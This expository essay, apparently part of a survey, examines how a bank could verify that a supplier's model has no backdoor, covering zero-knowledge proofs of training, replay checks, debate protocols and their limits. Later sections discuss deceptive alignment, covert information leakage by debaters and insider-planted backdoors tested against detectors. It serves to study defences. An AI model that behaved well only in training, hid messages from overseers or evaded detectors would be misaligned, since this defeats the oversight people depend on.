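*zkDL* (2023) presents what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a later system, Kaizen. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of VGG-11, an older image network.

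The largest models that such proofs now cover have about 13 billion weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves single steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small tables added to them. The proof covers the model's computation on the training examples, the calculation of the gradient, and the update. Xia and colleagues measured how long this takes on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory:

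| Model size | Input length | Time to prove one step | Compared with ordinary training | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 64 tokens | 38 s | 5,000 times as long | 12 s |
| 7 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 11,100 times as long | 40 s |
| 13 billion weights | 64 tokens | 45 s | No figure | 13 s |
| 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 327 s | No figure | 47 s |

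At the slowest of these speeds, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take 38 days to prove on one GPU and more than five days to verify. Combining the proofs makes verification much faster. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove and that a laptop can check the final combined proof in about 0.2 seconds. Both systems leave the base model frozen and don't prove how it was trained, so a backdoor in the base model could carry over into the fine-tuned one.

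Frontier training is far too large for existing proof methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe it as millions of steps on models with hundreds of billions of weights, spread over many machines. They cite an estimate that these methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. The methods also replace the GPU's floating-point arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed.

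Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid most of this cost by proving only random samples. The trainer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results during training, then prove on request that selected entries were correct. If at least 1% of the entries in a table are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks find no error is about 10⁻²⁰. The researchers estimate that the method would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away.

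The design depends on solving 13 open problems, and it doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Its designers consider the riskiest problem to be a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a million or more weights, which they say nobody has demonstrated. This seems to contradict their own description of VeriLoRA, unless they mean a proof of the original floating-point operations. Another plan, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, favors repeating sampled computations on isolated computers and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative alternative in case they mature.

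### Checking a sample of the steps

Repeating parts of the training already takes much less computation than proving all of it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random selection of steps. The method slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. The verifier needs the complete initial state, so the bank still has to ask where the initial weights came from.

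Random checks are good at catching a trainer who cheats often. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, and the bank repeats 50 of them. If Snoogle falsified 100 segments, the bank has a better than 99% chance of repeating at least one of those. If Snoogle falsified only one, the chance is 5%, yet one segment is enough to replace all the weights. The bank could also check the segments in which the weights changed most. *ReplayAudit* (2026) notes that Proof-of-Learning, a scheme from 2021, prioritizes large changes. Snoogle would then have to spread its changes over more segments, where random checks are more likely to find them.

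Liang and colleagues check the finished model instead of its training. The trainer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves the model's score on that data. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and verification took less than half a second. Since the auditor chooses the data after the commitment, the trainer can't tailor the model to the test. But the test measures only average performance, so a model with a well-hidden backdoor will pass it.

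### Seeing how someone made the model

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender who can see the whole training process might detect a trigger that is hidden from a defender who sees only the finished model. In their punctured-key circuit, for example, the bank can't recognise the trigger from the circuit alone. If it also had the original key K, it could compute the pseudorandom function on any given input and compare the result with the circuit's output. The two differ only on the trigger, so one comparison is enough to tell whether that input is the trigger.

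Christiano and colleagues point out that if an AI system learned to behave well only while it was being trained, its developers would have the training data and the rest of its history. That might be enough to find the trigger even in a network that nobody can interpret. But nobody has yet shown that an ordinary training history contains anything as useful as K, the short secret that makes the comparison trivial in the circuit.

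The bank is in a worse position than those developers because Snoogle controls the records. Snoogle would be very unlikely to hand over K, and a zero-knowledge proof wouldn't reveal it.

### What a training record can support

Suppose the bank chose the algorithm, supplied the data, generated the seed with Snoogle and checked a proof of every step. If the final fingerprint matches the delivered weights, the bank knows it has the model honest training would have produced from that seed. This rules out a backdoor planted by Snoogle during training or afterwards, which inspecting the weights can't do.

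A record can also support narrower claims. Liu and Sharma's system lets a verifier check whether the trainer used a particular example, and the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues could enforce a limit on total computation.

These claims hold only if the software proves the right statement. Xia and colleagues tested a modified version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's outputs. It still accepted the proof after they changed the weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

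Even a flawless training record can't show that the model is clean in behaviour. The 56 downloaded models in which Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors could all have come with valid proofs of training. An AI system that learned by itself to behave well only during training could have a valid proof too. And if someone slipped poisoned records into the bank's own data, Snoogle would install the backdoor by following its instructions exactly. The proof would help clear Snoogle of blame, but the bank would still have a backdoored model.

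## What does an unrefuted claim that a model is clean establish?

Suppose Snoogle trains a loan model for a bank and tells a regulator that the model is clean. The bank's experts look for a backdoor and find nothing. The regulator can't interpret the weights, so it has to judge Snoogle's claim by the experts' failure to refute it. That failure is good evidence only if the experts would probably have found a backdoor if there were one.

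*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through a contest of this kind. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who knows less than they do and picks the winner. Because only one can win, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

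### Checking a huge claim with a short debate

Suppose one debater, Alice, claims to know how many numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ are prime, and must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left after about 1,000 rounds. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and test whether that last number is prime, even though the claim covers far more numbers than anyone could check.

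"This model has no triggers" is a similar claim, because it says that the number of triggers among all possible records is zero. A refuter who knows a trigger can skip the halving and submit it directly. A refuter with unlimited computing power could find any trigger that exists, so if the judge can recognise triggers, that refuter's failure to submit one would prove the claim.

Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power, which the bank's experts don't have.

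Debates between people also depend on what the honest side can find. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges about short stories they hadn't read, while debaters who had read them argued for opposing answers. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 46% of the judges' mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or important evidence. More skilled debaters should miss less, because the evidence is in a text they can read. But skill doesn't help anyone find an undetectable backdoor, because the theorems cover every efficient refuter.

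### What the refuter would have to show

A witness is a short piece of evidence that lets a limited judge confirm that a claim is false. For the claim that a model is clean, the witness depends on the type of backdoor and on what the refuter can see.

| Backdoor and access | Witness against "clean" | Can an efficient refuter find it? | What the witness proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, queries only | A record that activates the backdoor | No, if signatures are unforgeable | Little by itself, because natural weaknesses also flip decisions |
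| Signature, open weights | The verifier inside the model | Yes, unless Snoogle has disguised it | Somebody added a mechanism that ordinary training doesn't produce |
| Random features (Fourier), open weights | The key s | No, if CLWE is hard | Somebody planted the key |
| Collision, open weights | The key z | No, if lattice problems are hard | Somebody planted the key, although honest models contain equally good ones |

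With open weights, a refuter can point to the signature verifier, and the judge only has to confirm what that part of the model does. If a competent refuter reads the whole model and finds no verifier, the judge has good reason to believe the model doesn't contain an undisguised one.

The Fourier key is just as easy to check and would convince any judge, but no efficient refuter can find it.

With the collision backdoor, a key proves that the backdoor was planted only because its holder couldn't have found the key by searching. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, the refuter could find a key for almost any model, backdoored or not, and the judge would learn almost nothing about Snoogle from seeing one. Unlimited computing power would therefore settle the dispute about a Fourier model but not about a collision model.

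Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Debating whether Snoogle chose its key before its weights is similar, because the weights contain almost no evidence either way. The judge needs outside evidence, such as a leaked key or a record of how Snoogle generated the random numbers.

A whistleblower who has a key may not want to publish it, because anyone could then use it. For the Fourier and collision backdoors, the whistleblower can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the key works without revealing it, since checking the key is ordinary arithmetic. Language models can be harder, because part of the check happens outside any program if the judge has to ask a person whether an output is harmful. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general method can keep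 the witness (here, the key) hidden in checks that rely on an outside source, even in a debate.

Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a secret molecule. To ask a laboratory whether the molecule passes a test, a judge would have to submit its structure, and so would have to learn what it is. The proof assumes that the source's answers are random, so it doesn't rule out hiding the witness in particular cases. They also show that the problem disappears if the source digitally signs its answers. The whistleblower can then prove, without revealing the trigger, that a trusted person judged the model's output harmful.

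### How much a passed inspection changes the odds

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 5% chance that Snoogle planted a backdoor. Let b be the share of backdoored models that pass an inspection and h the share of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor after a pass is

0.05b / (0.05b + 0.95h).

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being backdoored before it is inspected. If the backdoor is undetectable, backdoored and honest models pass the inspection at almost the same rate, so a pass leaves the probability at about 5%. If honest models always pass and backdoored ones pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it to 0.045/0.995, or about 4.5%. To lower it to 1%, the inspection would have to catch about 81% of backdoored models.

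Running more tests can help against a detectable backdoor. If ten independent tests each caught 10% of backdoored models, passing all ten would lower the probability that a model is backdoored from 5% to 1.8%. But ten efficient tests would not help against an undetectable backdoor, because a procedure that runs all ten is also an efficient distinguisher.

The collision backdoor isn't perfectly hidden, so an inspection can slightly change the probability that a model has one. In the earlier example with 100 outputs and 10,000 inputs, about 51.4% of honest models and 48.6% of backdoored ones pass the sum-of-squares test. Passing lowers the probability of a backdoor from 5% to 4.7% and failing raises it to 5.3%, but neither result should affect the bank's decision.

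Inspection is much more useful against ordinary backdoors. Suppose the bank's 5% consists of a 4% chance of an ordinary backdoor installed through poisoned data and a 1% chance of a cryptographic one. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner for language models detected 36 of 41 ordinary backdoors with no false positives. If an inspection of Snoogle's model were equally good, a pass would reduce the chance of an ordinary backdoor to about 0.5% and leave the chance of a cryptographic one at about 1%. The total would fall to 1.5%, and about two-thirds of the remaining risk would come from backdoors that the inspection can't detect.

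These figures are about whether someone planted a backdoor in the model. A failed search can provide stronger evidence about how the model behaves. The search for natural backdoors described in the first section found at least one in each of 56 ordinary models. If a similar search of Snoogle's model found none, that would be evidence that it has fewer natural weaknesses than most.

In a debate about a Fourier model, the refuter's most honest answer may be that nobody can tell. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater can justify it. Otherwise, anyone could avoid losing by claiming the question is too hard. Here the refuter could point to the random first layer and explain the theorem. The judge should then return to the original 5%, which must rest on other evidence, such as Snoogle's reputation and what it stands to gain.

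### When neither side can find the flaw

The same difficulty arises in debates unrelated to backdoors. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number whose prime factors nobody has published. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, so the honest debater knows at least one of these statements is false. But to say which one, the honest debater would need information about the factors that nobody knows how to compute.

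The bank's experts are in a worse position, because white-box undetectability means that no efficient test can detect a backdoor in the model, let alone locate it.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an unrefuted argument in two situations: when it is small enough that a search would find a single flaw, or when it is robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. The claim "no record is a trigger" fits neither, because it covers an enormous number of records and a single exception makes it false.

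Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, which have short proofs that a randomised checker can verify efficiently. A trigger is itself a short proof that a model has a trigger, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a model has none. If every trigger-free network had such a proof that an ordinary program could check, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

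The later paper *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces the honest debater's work to a polynomial amount of computation. The debaters still have to write out a complete argument that a person could check. Snoogle could write one for the calculation behind one loan decision, but not for the claim that its model has no triggers.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change who has to find the flaw:

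1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to these claims.
3. Alice picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits it further.
4. When the claims are small enough, human judgment settles them. Alice earns points along the way if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors, and larger errors earn more.

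Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't reliably pick the false one, and for any true claim Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, Bob's error falls to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing.

In the 2018 version, Snoogle's claim stands if the refuter can't find a flaw. In prover–estimator debate, Snoogle would have to show where the estimator's doubts are mistaken. This is safer for the bank, but an honest supplier might not be able to win either. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a win only if she can answer every smaller question correctly. An honest supplier knows it planted nothing, but it doesn't know which parts of the input space are free of natural weaknesses.

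The guarantee also requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. (A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's original definition of stability.) If Alice splits "no record is a trigger" into two claims, each covering half the records, their errors can add up, so ρ is 2. For records of 1,000 bits, she has to halve the set 1,000 times to reach a single record. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With 1,000 levels, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹, which is far too small to train anything with.

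The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average. If 5% of models contain triggers and Alice calls every model clean, she is right 95% of the time. Apart from a small error term, the theorem allows her to earn up to 95% of the payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice. The theorem therefore doesn't ensure that the debate will identify the models with triggers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the method for checking answers to difficult questions, not for finding planted backdoors.

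### Claims that a refuter can test

The judge can learn more from narrower claims. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge has to read if the claim concerns a single computation. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, and Bob either accepts her result or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads about log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob named, and three more to check it. If a loan model needs a trillion gates to make one decision, the judge reads about 43 bits.

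The paper's general theory assumes all-powerful debaters, but this dispute doesn't require them, because Bob can run the same computation and compare the results. If he has done so and doesn't object, the judge can be confident that the model produces the stated decision on this record.

Deciding whether the record is a trigger may be much harder. If the original model is a simple scoring rule, the refuter can relearn it and compare its decision on the record with that of the model under test. For a decision tree with independent inputs, the refuter can count the questions along the record's path. But with the punctured, obfuscated circuit, no efficient refuter can recognise the trigger even when given the record, so the refuter's failure to object is again no evidence for the claim.

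The gate-by-gate method also works for training. Suppose Snoogle committed to the data, the algorithm and a seed that it generated jointly with the bank. Another company could repeat the training and point to the first step where its result differs from Snoogle's. Even if training used 10²¹ gates, the judge would read only about 73 bits. The other company would need as much computing power as Snoogle, and both would have to round numbers the same way. If the other company repeats the whole run and finds no difference, the judge can conclude that Snoogle followed the agreed procedure, although the procedure or the data may still contain a backdoor.

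A claim about a mitigated output can be robust in the way Barnes and Christiano require. The line method for nearly linear scores takes the median of many estimates and works even if about a third of them are bad. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example, in which two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The same calculation applies to the median if two-thirds of the estimates are good.

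To change the median, Snoogle would have to corrupt the model's answers on a noticeable share of ordinary records, and an accuracy test would detect this. The refuter can also challenge the method's assumptions by finding real records that don't fit them. A few hundred records may be enough to reveal a poor fit, so if the refuter raises no such challenge, that would be some evidence that the assumptions hold.

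### AI systems that behave well only in training

An AI company may face the same question about its own model, even if everyone involved is honest. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which an AI system works out what its training rewards and performs well, but behaves differently when it sees signs that it is no longer in training. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor. A reliably cooperative model corresponds to the original function, and the deceptive model to the backdoored one. The trigger is a situation in which the deceptive model stops cooperating. The training process fills the attacker's role, since nobody plants this backdoor.

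Training a system through debate might not remove such behaviour. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI research agent won't sabotage its developer's work. The argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the agent won't become much less honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. A deceptive agent could debate very well in training and still become dishonest later. If it misbehaved on one input in a billion, a million training debates would have about a 0.1% chance of including such an input. The plan includes further training while the agent is in use, but if triggers remained this rare, that training would probably miss them too.

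*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater can convey unrelated information through small choices among acceptable statements. Each choice may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the comparison between deceptive systems and backdoors. Their defences work because the trigger is random, but a deceptive system would misbehave when its own reasoning suggested that it was safe to do so. In the voting defence, the relearned models come from a similar learning process, so they might become deceptive too. If most of them misbehaved on the same input, the misbehaviour would win the vote.

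The voting theorem doesn't apply to a deceptive model, even one that rarely differs from a cooperative model, because the trigger isn't random. ARC argues that the two should disagree rarely enough to meet the theorem's limit on ε, since training would correct a deceptive model that often differed during training. Other ways of looking for a more "normal" version of the model could also fail, since they may favour general, goal-directed strategies, and deception could be one of these.

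A mechanistic defence might work better. Some part of a deceptive network has to infer that training is over, and that part should be active when the model misbehaves but inactive on most training inputs. A monitor that detected this activity could flag the input without training any new models. Christiano and colleagues have few examples of such defences, and the one they prove works, for decision trees, is far simpler than anything that would work on a modern network.

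Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce the kind of cryptographic obfuscation used in the impossibility proof. Long-term research might therefore produce tools that reveal a deceptive mechanism that no cryptography protects, but no efficient tool can reveal a well-hidden Fourier key unless CLWE turns out to be easy to solve.

Whether cryptography hides the mechanism matters less for an inspection today, because the informal obfuscation that ARC describes may be enough to hide it. Suppose current tools would catch 10% of deceptive models and never flag a cooperative one. A pass would then lower the probability that a model is deceptive from 5% to about 4.5%, whether the other 90% escape because of cryptography or because nobody understands the network well enough. The network probably contains no cryptographic puzzle, but that alone doesn't make a failed search strong evidence that the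 model is clean.

The company does have the training record, which a bank usually lacks and which might help it recognise a trigger. ARC proposes a version of the game in which the defender can see how the attacker computed the backdoored function. In another version, the trigger would no longer be random, and the attacker could choose any trigger that meets a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. These games would be closer to deceptive alignment, but the existing theorems don't establish who would win them.

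### A backdoor planted by an insider

Most of these differences disappear if an employee of the AI company plants the backdoor. An employee who controls the training can, like Snoogle, choose the trigger, tamper with the random numbers, or deliberately obfuscate part of the model. The cryptographic theorems then apply directly to the kinds of network they cover. The employee may also know which detectors the company uses and can test the backdoor against them before the inspection.

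The training record helps only if the employee can't alter it. Suppose the company keeps the seed and the fingerprints of the training data on a system that the employee doesn't control. If the employee replaces the random first layer with one that contains a Fourier key, anyone who repeats the training will find a mismatch in the initial weights. But repeating the training won't expose poisoned examples that the employee added to the data before the company recorded the fingerprints.
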